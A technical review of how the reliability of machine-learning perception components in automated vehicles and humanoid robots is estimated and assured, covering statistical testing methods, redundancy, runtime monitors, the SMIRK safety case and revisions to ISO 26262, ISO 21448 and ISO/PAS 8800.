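Test images seldom occur in the same proportions as images in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, correct for this by dividing all possible inputs into small cells. If Opᵢ is the probability that an input in operation falls into cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that cell, the overall failure probability is

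λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

The method has four steps:

1. Choose cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same label. The smallest distance between examples with different labels gives the maximum size.
2. Estimate how often operation produces inputs in each cell, using a smoothed version of the collected data.
3. Sample random inputs in each cell and count how often the model gets them wrong.
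4. Combine the results, together with their uncertainty.

The third step covers slightly altered versions of the collected examples, which an ordinary test set leaves out. In a demonstration with points on a square, Dong and colleagues divided the square into 62,500 cells. They estimated a failure probability of 0.49 percent, compared with 0.30 percent when every cell counted equally. The first estimate was higher because the model made most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where inputs were most common.

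The uncertainty of this estimate is unclear. Dong and colleagues give an upper bound of 0.4899 percent, barely above the estimate. That bound matches their formula only if the figures they list as variances are actually standard deviations. If they are variances, the formula gives a bound of about 0.9 percent.

Many cells contain no collected example and so have no label. For these cells, Dong and colleagues take the model's most frequent answer as the correct one. They assume the model does better than random guessing in every cell. But a model that consistently overlooks a certain kind of pedestrian violates this assumption, and the method would count its wrong answers as right. These are the persistent errors that matter most for the stopped car and the taxiway sign.

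Images also have far too many possible cells to examine. Dong and colleagues therefore use a second network to compress each image into a few numbers, estimate the profile from those numbers, and examine a random sample of cells. They applied this method to a simulated underwater vehicle and to a small ground robot that recognises traffic signs. The result also depends on the second network, because features it discards cannot affect the estimated profile.

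### Bounds from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to a model's answers without assuming anything about the shape of the data's distribution. Suppose a sign classifier gives each possible label a confidence score. The developers run it on 999 labelled images not used for training and record how far the correct label's score falls short of full confidence on each image. They take the 990th smallest shortfall as a cutoff. For a new image, the classifier returns every label whose shortfall is no larger than the cutoff.

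If the new image comes from the same source as the others, the shortfall of its correct label is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th. The returned set therefore contains the correct label with a probability of at least 990/1,000, or 99 percent.

Conformal prediction can also give a lower bound on how often the classifier's single best answer is right. If the prediction set contains only that answer for 97 percent of images and omits the correct label for at most 1 percent, the answer must be right for at least 96 percent. Pai cites a 2024 paper by Scheerer, Take and Klamroth that uses conformal prediction to derive lower bounds on the reliability of neural networks. He points out that such methods start from a trained model and its data, whereas his own starts from the safety limit.

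The guarantee is an average over all images, so it can hold even when failures are frequent in a rare condition such as fog. Developers can calibrate separately for fog, but the guarantee is not very informative if they have few foggy images. For a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, they would need at least 4,999 independent calibration images per condition before the cutoff could exclude anything.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

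Subjective logic represents the difference between a well-tested 65 percent and a guess of 65 percent. It divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures, these are

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

In subjective logic, the expected success rate is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty, usually half. Pai notes that Burton, Herd and Zacchi used subjective logic in 2024 to evaluate safety requirements for pedestrian detection, but did not show how to derive the requirements from a system's safety objectives.

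Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep a separate opinion for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night. They tested a YOLOv12 detector on BDD100K, a collection of varied road images, and counted how many of the labelled people it found:

| Condition | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
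| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The first row looks very certain, but it applies to none of the difficult conditions. Herd and colleagues combined the separate opinions, weighting each by how often its condition occurred. The combined opinion had the same expected recall but 21 times the uncertainty, because it included the doubt about rare conditions and about their frequency.

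They recommend collecting more data in fog or restricting use there. The 22 observations already justify the restriction. If the observations are independent, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for recall in fog is about 8 to 45 percent, well below the average. It takes a larger sample to show that a detector is good enough than to show that it is bad.

The method can also use data from cars on the road. If a car's weather classifier assigns a probability of 80 percent to clear weather and 20 percent to fog, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 failures in clear weather and 0.2 in fog. The resulting estimates can be wrong when the classifier is unreliable. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-weather results to fog, the expected recall in fog rose noticeably.

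Subjective logic does not reduce the amount of testing needed. With the usual starting assumption and no failures in n observations, the corresponding 95 percent bound on the failure rate is again about 3/n. The uncertainty depends only on the number of observations, so it is too low if they are not independent. The people in this test came from a set of 10,000 images, and people in the same image share the same fog.

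### Does a target verified in clear weather hold in rain?

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) tests whether developers can rely on a target in conditions other than the one where they verified it. The detector consists of four PointPillars networks that look for cars in LiDAR data. It reports a car only if at least three of the networks agree and the detection's uncertainty does not exceed a threshold. The two measures of uncertainty are how much the networks disagree about the car's position and size, and how unsure they are that a car is there.

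The target limits false detections, which can cause ghost braking. Patel and Jung calculated the share of accepted detections that were wrong in each frame, and the average over all frames had to stay below a limit. They set target limits of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 percent in advance, and added 5 and 10 percent for exploration. They used a statistical procedure called Learn then Test to choose a threshold for accepting detections that meets the limit with 95 percent confidence in one condition. They then applied the same threshold in another condition and calculated a 95 percent interval for the share of wrong detections.

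| Outcome | Meaning | What developers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | The whole interval is within the limit | Use the threshold, if it keeps enough correct detections |
| Not applicable | The whole interval is above the limit | Choose another threshold, restrict where the car drives, or add a safeguard |
| Not determined | The interval includes the limit | Record more data and treat the condition as unverified |
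| No threshold selected | No threshold passed in the first condition | Record more data or ask for a different limit |

The tests compared near with far distances and clear weather with rain. As a control, they also transferred thresholds between two detectors, one trained on KITTI and the other on a larger data set, nuScenes. Each test was repeated with five random divisions of the data.

With every frame treated as independent, 168 of the 240 outcomes were either "applicable" or "not applicable". At the 1 percent limit, only a transfer from the nuScenes detector to the KITTI detector failed in all five divisions, though some changes of distance failed in one or three of them. At the 10 percent limit, thresholds often failed when they were chosen at near distance and applied at far distance, or chosen in clear weather and applied in rain.

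When each continuous recording was counted as one unit, only five of the 240 outcomes were conclusive. All five were "applicable" at the 10 percent limit. So few were conclusive because, under the zero-failure rule, a limit of 1 percent requires at least 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it. The test needs more recordings because it is allowed only half the error probability. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, of which 24 show rain in daylight.

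At about 20 seconds each, 667 recordings would amount to less than four hours of driving, but they would be difficult to collect because they must come from different places and rainy days. For the 0.01 percent limit, the team would need about 67,000 recordings.

The frame-based results overstate the evidence, but they show how a transfer can fail unnoticed. With a threshold chosen for the 10 percent limit, the average share of wrong detections rose from 9 percent in clear weather to 17 percent in rain. AUROC, a common score for how well an uncertainty measure separates right from wrong detections, did not reveal this increase because it does not depend on the share of detections that are wrong. It stayed about the same, at 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain. The rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not have caused the increase.

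Thresholds that met the 1 percent limit after a transfer kept at most 29 percent of the correct detections. A detector that rejects everything would meet any limit on false detections, so Patel and Jung recommend a second target for missed objects.

Their error rates are weak evidence of how often commercial detectors err. The nuScenes networks had only about half the usual training and found fewer than half of the labelled cars. But the shortage of independent recordings would affect any detector tested on these data sets.

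Testing many conditions also increases the number of trials needed in each. With 20 conditions and a 5 percent chance of a false pass in each, at least one false pass is quite likely if the detector is bad in all of them. To keep the overall probability at 5 percent, the team can allow 0.25 percent per condition, which raises the zero-failure rule from 3/L to 6/L. For the sign detector, that would be 30,000 approaches in each condition and 600,000 in total.

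### What crash rates can settle

A component test cannot reveal a mistake in the argument that links the detector to the crash rate. Counting a driverless fleet's crashes does not depend on that argument, because the count includes crashes from every cause, even causes nobody listed. However, developers need a great deal of driving to learn anything about the worst outcomes.

The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimated that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The zero-failure rule gives the lower end of this range. Road traffic in the United States causes roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. Estimating a similar rate to within 5 percent would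 require data on about 1,500 deaths, or 150 billion miles of driving. The report concluded that the test fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, so test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. He read from RAND's graph that about a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year, would be enough to compare crash rates with 95 percent confidence. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still prevent most crashes from becoming fatal.

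This works if driverless cars have the same mix of crashes as human drivers. Seat belts do not protect pedestrians, though, and a car that avoids most minor collisions but sometimes fails to recognise a person could have a low crash rate and a high death rate.

The following invented example shows what a fleet could establish after 100 million miles. In the first two rows, it has half as many events as human drivers would have over the same distance:

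| Event | Expected with human drivers | Observed in the fleet | Fleet's rate relative to human drivers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash | 300 | 150 | 42 to 59% |
| Crash with a serious injury | 20 | 10 | 24 to 92% |
| Death | 1 | 0 | 0 to 370% |

The fleet clearly has fewer crashes, and probably fewer serious injuries. But even with no deaths observed, its death rate could be more than three times that of human drivers. The intervals also leave out uncertainty in the human rate. Many minor crashes go unreported, and a robotaxi may drive on slower or better-lit roads than the average driver, so the comparison must use the same roads and the same definition of a crash.

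A low crash rate does not show that the detector meets its own error limit. Other sensors, cautious driving or the reactions of other road users may have compensated for its errors, and they may not do so as well when the company expands to another city.

Developers start with some knowledge of a car's safety. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to the same mailing list, describes work on how much accident-free driving adds to their initial confidence. Strong claims remain hard to prove, and the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

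### Evidence after retraining

The zero-failure rule applies to one fixed model. If the team finds a missed sign on approach 14,000 and retrains the detector, it has a new model that has not been tested on any approaches. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about repairs to ordinary software. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it may make the program. They thought the only way to gain confidence in the repair was to run the software for a long time without a failure. The problem is more serious for a neural network because retraining can change all its parameters, whereas a programmer may change only one line.

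The old results do not apply to the new model, but the team can run it on the same 15,000 recorded approaches in a few hours. This is a valid test only if the recordings had no influence on the new model. If the team added the missed sign to the training data, it has to remove that approach and any similar ones from the test. Repeated use also weakens the test. If 20 versions that exceed the error limit each had an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 64 percent. The team can reserve some recordings for the final version, or allow a lower chance of wrongly passing on each attempt.

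Replaying recordings works well for a sign detector that only alerts the crew. It is less reliable for a car that drives itself, because a different detection would have changed the car's speed and position, and therefore the images that followed.

Old results can also help in a comparison of the two models, because

P(new model wrong) ≤ P(old model wrong) + P(the two models disagree).

Suppose the old model passed 30,000 approaches, so we can be 95 percent confident that its failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴. If the new model then agrees with it on 30,000 fresh approaches, we can be 95 percent confident that the probability of the two disagreeing is also at most 10⁻⁴. Together, these results limit the new model's failure probability to 2 × 10⁻⁴ with at least 90 percent confidence. Testing the new model directly for the same limit would take half as many fresh approaches, but they would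 all need labels. With the comparison, a company could run the new model silently in its customers' vehicles and have people label only the disagreements. If the new model is an improvement, some disagreements will occur because the old model was wrong, and the labels will show which model was right.

A team using subjective logic might instead carry over the old results at a discount, for example by counting 15,000 successes as 1,500. The discount should reflect how similar the two models are. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that no convincing measure of similarity existed for software, and two networks that agree on nearly every test image may still differ on the rare ones. Without such a measure, the team has to use its judgement to set the discount, and its choice can determine whether the new version passes.

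## Reducing risk with redundancy, monitors and operating limits

A limit on crashes applies to the whole vehicle, so the detector does not have to meet it alone. Suppose a car may fail to react to at most one pedestrian in 5,000, and its detector misses one in 20. The rest of the system must then deal with all but one in 250 of the people the detector misses. Developers have several ways to achieve this:

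| Measure | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking objects over time | Misses that last only a few images | The detector never finds the person, or loses them for too long |
| A second sensor or model | Errors that rarely coincide with those of the first | Both miss the same person |
| A simpler conventional channel, such as a radar rule | A task that programmers can specify | It brakes for harmless objects |
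| A plausibility check | A rule that correct outputs obey | A wrong output also obeys it |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Training data that show what is familiar | The detector fails on a familiar-looking image, or the check rejects a real person |
| A restricted ODD | A reliable way to recognise its limits | The car drives into fog without recognising it |
| A safe fallback | A safe state and enough time to reach it | The car stops too late, or stopping is itself dangerous |

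### Splitting an ASIL between two elements

ISO 26262 allows for redundancy through ASIL decomposition, in which two independent elements can have lower ASILs than the requirement that each satisfies. According to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, two ASIL B elements can together satisfy an ASIL D requirement, and an A and a B element can satisfy ASIL C. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the two elements' levels must add up to the original level. Developers can therefore also split ASIL D into C and A.

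*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) found no way other than redundancy to lower the ASIL of a learned component once the hazard analysis is complete. It recommends at least three redundant components that either use different kinds of input or have different models, training data and development teams. Each component may still need measures against systematic failures at the original ASIL.

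For emergency braking, the right way to combine detectors depends on the hazard. The following figures assume that each detector misses 5 percent of pedestrians and that the misses are independent:

| Design | Pedestrians missed | What causes ghost braking |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5% | One false detection |
| Two detectors, either of which can trigger braking | 0.25% | A false detection by either |
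| Two detectors that must agree | 9.75% | The same false detection by both |
| Three detectors, of which two must agree | 0.73% | The same false detection by two |

Developers cannot split the ASIL D requirement against ghost braking between two detectors if either one can trigger braking, because each can violate the requirement alone. They can split it if both detectors must agree before the car brakes, but the car then fails to detect almost twice as many people as it would with one detector.

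Building two detectors to ASIL B does not show that the pair is accurate enough, so developers still have to estimate how often both fail at once.

### How often two detectors fail together

If two detectors each miss 5 percent of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of cases. If instead a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that also affects the other, such as dark clothing, these shared misses make up 0.5 percent of cases. The remaining misses, 4.5 percent for each detector, coincide by chance in another 0.2 percent, so the pair misses 0.7 percent of pedestrians.

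The shared misses matter even more when the detectors are good:

| Miss rate of each detector | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, if a tenth of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.70% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0101% |

If two detectors share a tenth of their misses, adding the second can reduce misses by at most a factor of ten. Engineers also allow for shared failures in conventional hardware. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses 10 percent as a conservative share of common-cause failures in its analysis of an industrial emergency stop.

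Neural networks may share far more of their errors. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, show that if two networks each fail with a small probability p, and their failures have correlation ρ, then

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p².

In one experiment, pairs of small networks were trained to recognise handwritten letters. The correlation between their errors was 0.71 when both networks learned from the same images, and 0.58 when they had separate images, different architectures and different starting parameters. In the second case, each network was wrong on about 10 percent of letters. With that correlation, both were wrong on about 6.5 percent, compared with 1.1 percent if their errors had been independent. On small colour photographs, the correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.65. Separate training images accounted for nearly all of the improvement,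 and changing the architecture made little difference.

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried training networks to make different mistakes. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Showing each network a three-dimensional digit from a different direction, as a simple substitute for different sensors, worked better but still left too much correlation. These were small classifiers, and the experiments did not compare cameras with radar or LiDAR, whose errors have more varied physical causes.

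Outside perception, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured an association of 0.92 between the failures of AI agents that shared a model. Switching one agent to a different model reduced the association in all six comparisons. Choosing a model from a different vendor rather than the same vendor made no consistent difference, but the study tried only one of each.

Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing that two detectors fail independently takes about as much data as testing the pair directly, so relying on independence does not reduce the testing needed. If independence were already established, each detector could miss one sign in 70 and the pair would meet the limit of one missed sign in 5,000. A team could verify the one-in-70 rate with a few hundred approaches.

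### Checking outputs against rules

A second model can also check the first. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a monitor calculates a safety zone around the car's path and compares the object lists from several learned perception systems within it. A majority of the systems must confirm each object, and their estimates of its class, distance and size must agree within tolerances taken from the hazard analysis. Ignoring objects outside the zone avoids many unnecessary alarms. However, the monitor cannot detect a pedestrian that all the systems miss, because it only compares the objects they report.

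Other checks use rules about how a correct output behaves over time. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) automatically turn a formal rule into a small conventional program that checks whether the detector follows it. Their example rule requires the detector to report a pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of images. In one simulated drive, glare made the detector lose a nearby pedestrian for 12 images. The monitor raised an alarm because a tracked person had vanished without leaving the area.

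The monitor ran with a YOLOv4 detector in 200 simulated scenarios. In 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times without warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. The 95 percent interval for the detection rate is about 79 to 99 percent. In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6 percent per scenario. A 3.6 percent rate would be far too high if every alarm made the car brake hard.

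The high detection rate is less impressive than it looks because Yang and Wang counted failures by checking whether the detector violated the same rule that the monitor enforces. In the two cases the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose another rule that forbids this mistake, but a car can apply it only if something other than the detector identifies the object as a person.

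### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Many errors can't be seen in the output, so developers also monitor the input and the network itself. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three types of monitor, using the example of a network that finds the runway during landing. One checks whether the system is still within its ODD, another checks for inputs unlike the training data, and the third is meant to predict when the model will be wrong.

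A monitor for unfamiliar inputs addresses the problem only indirectly. Dario and colleagues explain that a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on one that resembles its training data. For example, pedestrians in dark clothing may be hard to see even if they are common in the training set.

Such monitors can also reject too many normal inputs. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) tested three older methods on four image classifiers. With the threshold set to reject 95 percent of pictures from an unfamiliar collection, the methods also rejected 46 to 72 percent of normal pictures. For one classifier, all three methods rated random noise as more normal than real pictures, although they recognised noise much better on the other three classifiers.

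Newer monitors focus on missed objects. Yatbaz and colleagues found that tracking a LiDAR detector's internal activity over time predicted misses better than examining it at a single moment, but they present their monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) adds a separate, general-purpose vision model to predict when a detector has missed a person. This can help when the detector's own internal signals look normal.

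### The SMIRK safety case

The SMIRK project shows what happens when a team puts such a monitor into a complete system. Borg and colleagues published the entire safety case for its pedestrian detector, together with the software and data. They followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which covers the learned component within a larger system, whereas a standard such as UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle. AMLAS asks for 34 items of evidence and argument in six stages:

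| AMLAS stage | What the SMIRK team produced |
|---|---|
| Scope | A description of the system, its ODD and the requirements for the learned component |
| Safety requirements | Numerical limits on errors, which engineers from the partner organisations reviewed |
| Data | Requirements for relevant, complete, balanced and accurate data, and simulated images to meet them |
| Learning | A record of the training and a first round of tests |
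| Verification | Tests by a separate team on images that had no influence on training |
| Deployment | Tests of the whole system in the simulator, and a log of known errors |

AMLAS sets out what kinds of evidence a team needs, but the team has to choose its own limits and justify them.

The team assigned both hazards, missed pedestrians and ghost braking, to the learned component. Besides the limits on missed and false detections, the requirements included locating pedestrians to within 50 centimetres and processing at least ten images a second. SMIRK's operational design domain excluded darkness, speeds above 70 km/h, other traffic and pedestrians who were not upright.

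When the radar reports an imminent collision, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to the detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network, called an autoencoder, compresses that part of the image into a small set of numbers and tries to reconstruct it from them. The autoencoder learned to do this with the training images, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar object, and SMIRK does not brake. A conventional program then applies simple rules, such as that pedestrians stay on the ground.

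This supervisor examines only the pedestrians that the detector reports. It can therefore remove false detections but can never recover a missed person, and each time it rejects a real pedestrian, it adds a miss. The results on 208,884 verification images show both effects:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
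| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the supervisor, the detector would have exceeded the limit on false detections. With it, SMIRK rejected every cube and pyramid in the verification images but missed about 18 times as many nearby pedestrians. SMIRK also failed the last requirement's original limit of 1 percent, but Borg and colleagues reported a pass because they tested against 3 percent.

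The extra misses varied widely among the three simulated people in the verification images: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The supervisor increased misses from 74 to 87 for the woman and from 54 to 2,600 for the worker. The training images had contained no construction workers, so the supervisor apparently treated some images of him as unfamiliar. Detecting road workers is especially important on a real road. SMIRK also never re-evaluates an object after the supervisor rejects it, so one mistake can last for the whole encounter.

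In tests of the complete system, SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. SMIRK slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s in one but barely slowed in the other. It never braked for a geometric shape in 13 scenarios or in 13 slightly altered versions. If these 26 runs count as independent, they are still compatible with a ghost-braking rate of up to 11 percent in such cases.

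Borg and colleagues conclude that the evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's narrow ODD, but they warn against using it in a real vehicle. The safety case leaves several things unproven:

- **Variety of people.** The verification images came from 1,848 scenarios with only three human figures, so they contain much less information than their number suggests.
- **Variety of other objects.** The simulator contained nothing that the team had not added, and the only objects it had to reject were simple shapes. Animals, signs and posters were absent.
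- **Partly visible people.** With the supervisor, SMIRK found only 78 percent of pedestrians at the edge of the image.
- **Close objects.** The autoencoder was so unreliable at short range that the team switched it off below 10 metres.
- **Ghost braking in traffic.** No test included a following vehicle.
- **Radar.** Every simulated pedestrian had the same radar signature.

### An error limit for the monitor

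SMIRK's autoencoder is also a learned component, so critics can object that it only moves the problem from the detector to the monitor. Developers who rely on a monitor to catch a detector's errors need to know how often it fails to catch them. In the example at the start of this section, the monitor may overlook at most one in 250 of the detector's misses. By the zero-failure rule, a team would have to observe 750 independent misses and see the monitor catch them all. With a detector that misses one pedestrian in 20, collecting these takes 15,000 encounters, as many as testing the detector and monitor together. The team can save time by provoking misses in a simulator, but only if the simulated misses resemble those on the road.

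Evidence for monitors this good is scarce. Salvi and colleagues compared five monitors for a camera-based detector on about 2,300 images, of which only about a dozen contained a hazardous miss. Their figures imply the following:

| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Images rejected unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes classifier | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
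| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Their own rule-based monitor | 0% | 3% |

A monitor that rejects 77 percent of images at random would catch about 77 percent of the misses, so the neural network did little better than chance. The comparison had too few hazardous misses to show which monitor is best, but none came close to catching 249 out of 250.

The objection does not apply to monitors that are not learned. For example, assessors can read Yang and Wang's conventional program and check it against its rule, although someone still has to show that the rule covers the dangerous errors. A learned monitor can still be worthwhile even if it does not meet a strict limit, as long as it gets no more credit in the safety case than the tests support.

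*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also lists outdated information, wrong thresholds and too many alerts among the causes of monitor failure. It recommends specifying the signal, threshold, required response and response deadline for each monitored condition. The deadline matters because a correct alarm may still be useless if it comes half a second before a collision.

### Restricting where the system operates

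Developers can keep the system out of conditions where errors are common, rather than rely on a monitor to catch individual errors. In the earlier example where night rain made up 20 percent of driving, excluding it reduces the overall miss rate from 2.8 percent to 1 percent.

Avoiding night rain requires the car to recognise it. If the car fails to do this 10 percent of the time, the miss rate is 1.2 percent, and a fifth of the remaining misses occur in the rain it was supposed to avoid. The Tesla crashes in poor visibility involved the same problem. Restrictions also make a system less useful. Salvi and colleagues' limits excluded about 13 percent of their validation images.

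### When stopping is not safe

When a monitor raises an alarm or the car leaves its ODD, the system needs a safe response. According to Yang and Wang, it can stop in a controlled way, switch to a backup, or continue with reduced performance, for example at a lower speed and with a larger gap to the car ahead. They consider a simple backup without AI more robust than a second learned model. The backup must not depend on whatever has just failed. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared sensor, model or timing fault can defeat both the check on an action and the fallback.

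SMIRK's fallback is to leave the brakes off when it detects an unfamiliar object, which is acceptable only because a driver is watching the road. A driverless car with the same fallback would sometimes hit the object. It would have to slow down instead, but slowing too suddenly could cause a rear-end collision.

Most industrial machines become safe when a switch cuts their power, and engineers can calculate how often such switches fail. Ding and colleagues cite a rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for one pair of switches. But legged robots need active control even to stand still, so a walking humanoid that loses power falls and may injure someone. To stop safely, it has to keep balancing, and if one foot is in the air, it usually has to finish the step first.

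Ding and colleagues tested this with a Unitree G1 humanoid in a small work area. When someone breaks a light beam across the entrance, a conventional safety controller radios the robot to stop. They estimate that the whole response takes up to 1.1 seconds, mostly for the robot to come to a halt. In 12 trials they cut the radio link, and each time the robot stopped within 1.3 seconds without falling. Twelve stops without a fall are still compatible with a fall rate of up to 22 percent, and nobody has established a failure rate for the robot's balancing software, so the team claims no safety level for the complete system.

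*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a neural network that predicts whether a robot can still stop without falling, so that the robot can begin to stop while it is still safe to do so. The network learns from simulated stops and has also run on a real robot. Ding and colleagues point out that it provides a probability, not a guarantee that an assessor could certify. Its developers would have to show how often it wrongly predicts that a stop will be safe.

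## Changes to the road-vehicle standards

Individual research groups and companies developed most of the methods described so far, and whether other carmakers must use anything similar depends on the standards and the approval rules. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, and ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to components that use AI. ISO is revising all three. UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 cover the safety of a whole automated vehicle.

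### ISO 26262 and its third edition

ISO 26262 assumes that a system is safe if it does everything in its definition. Werling and colleagues give the example of an automated car whose definition does not require it to slow down on a bad surface. Hitting a pothole at full speed is then not a malfunction, so analysts will not rate the hazard and nobody will write a requirement to prevent it.

They see a bigger obstacle in the principle that developers must resolve every error they find, because intensive testing of a perception system always reveals more.

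In early 2024, the testing company UL expected the third edition to solve part of this problem by adapting Part 6, which covers software, to machine learning and giving guidance on training data (*What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*, 2024). UL made this prediction before the new Part 6 was drafted. Work on it began in October 2024, according to the project entry at the German standards body, DIN (*Road vehicles*).

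The latest working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, whose comment period closed on 3 March 2026, still covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. It notes that other standards can complement it. ISO 21448 still covers cases where a detector misses a pedestrian although nothing is broken.

The draft also exempts systems already under development when the new edition appears, but it covers later alterations to them, with a safety process adapted to the alteration. Retraining a detector would presumably count as an alteration.

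ISO's project pages show which stage a draft has reached, but not when it will be published. Ward (2025), head of functional safety at the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, gave the end of 2027 as the likely publication date in the slides *Developments in ISO 26262*. In a later timetable, *Automotive Standards Update*, the training company Omnex expects another draft in late 2026, a formal vote on a draft standard in late 2027, and publication in the second quarter of 2028. Omnex also says that the software part has attracted the most comments, about 300, and lists the validation of machine learning among the gaps that the committees still need to address.

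Researchers have proposed larger changes to ISO 26262. Iyenghar (2025), in *Bridging Gaps in ISO 26262 for Testing Machine Learning (ML) Systems*, would add machine-learning phases to the standard's life cycle. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) would add transferability and predictability to the controllability rating and report the evidence separately for each part of the operational design domain.

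### ISO 21448 and acceptable risk

Abbaspour and colleagues list the principles that developers can use to justify the acceptable-risk criteria that ISO 21448 requires. For example, the new system may have to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces, or its benefits may have to outweigh any new risks. These principles do not set a numerical threshold, so a developer who promises to match a competent human driver still has to find out how often such drivers crash.

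This is manageable for driver assistance. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system that could leave the lane through a violent steering movement or a gentle drift. Nobody could control the violent movement, so a simple limiter developed to ASIL D prevents it. A driver can usually correct the drift, so this failure is rated QM and falls outside ISO 26262. Under ISO 21448, the developers might allow one such failure every 1,000 hours. By the zero-failure rule, 3,000 hours of driving without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that the system meets this limit.

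The division no longer works at level 3, where the driver may be looking away. Perception then has to meet strict requirements for both faults and performance. Werling and colleagues write that ISO 21448 suggests breaking down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into performance targets for components, but is vague about how. It does no more than mention essential methods such as simulating random scenarios.

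ISO began studying a working draft of the second edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* on 3 July 2026. The new edition still covers hazards caused by insufficient specifications or insufficient performance. Omnex expects the formal draft in the last quarter of 2028, which would put publication in 2029 at the earliest.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

In November 2024, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues found in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that the car industry's standards paid less attention to data and to a system's whole life cycle than general AI standards did. A month later, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers both. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full international standard.

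ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) says in its introduction that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptable risk. It therefore focuses on how to build a safety argument for each project. It applies to any safety-related use of AI in a car, including engine controllers, which ISO 21448 does not cover.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for the British standards body BSI, lists many of the requirements. Together with the descriptions by Abbaspour and colleagues, they give the following life cycle:

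| Clause | Subject | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Assurance argument | Argue from evidence that the AI system meets its safety requirements |
| 9 | Safety requirements | Define the possible inputs, and trace each requirement to one from the vehicle team or to a possible cause of errors |
| 10 | Design | Justify the choice of model and add measures against its remaining errors |
| 11 | Data | Analyse how gaps in the data could violate a safety requirement, and write data requirements to prevent this |
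| 12 | Verification and validation | Test the components and the integrated system, with pass and fail criteria for each test |
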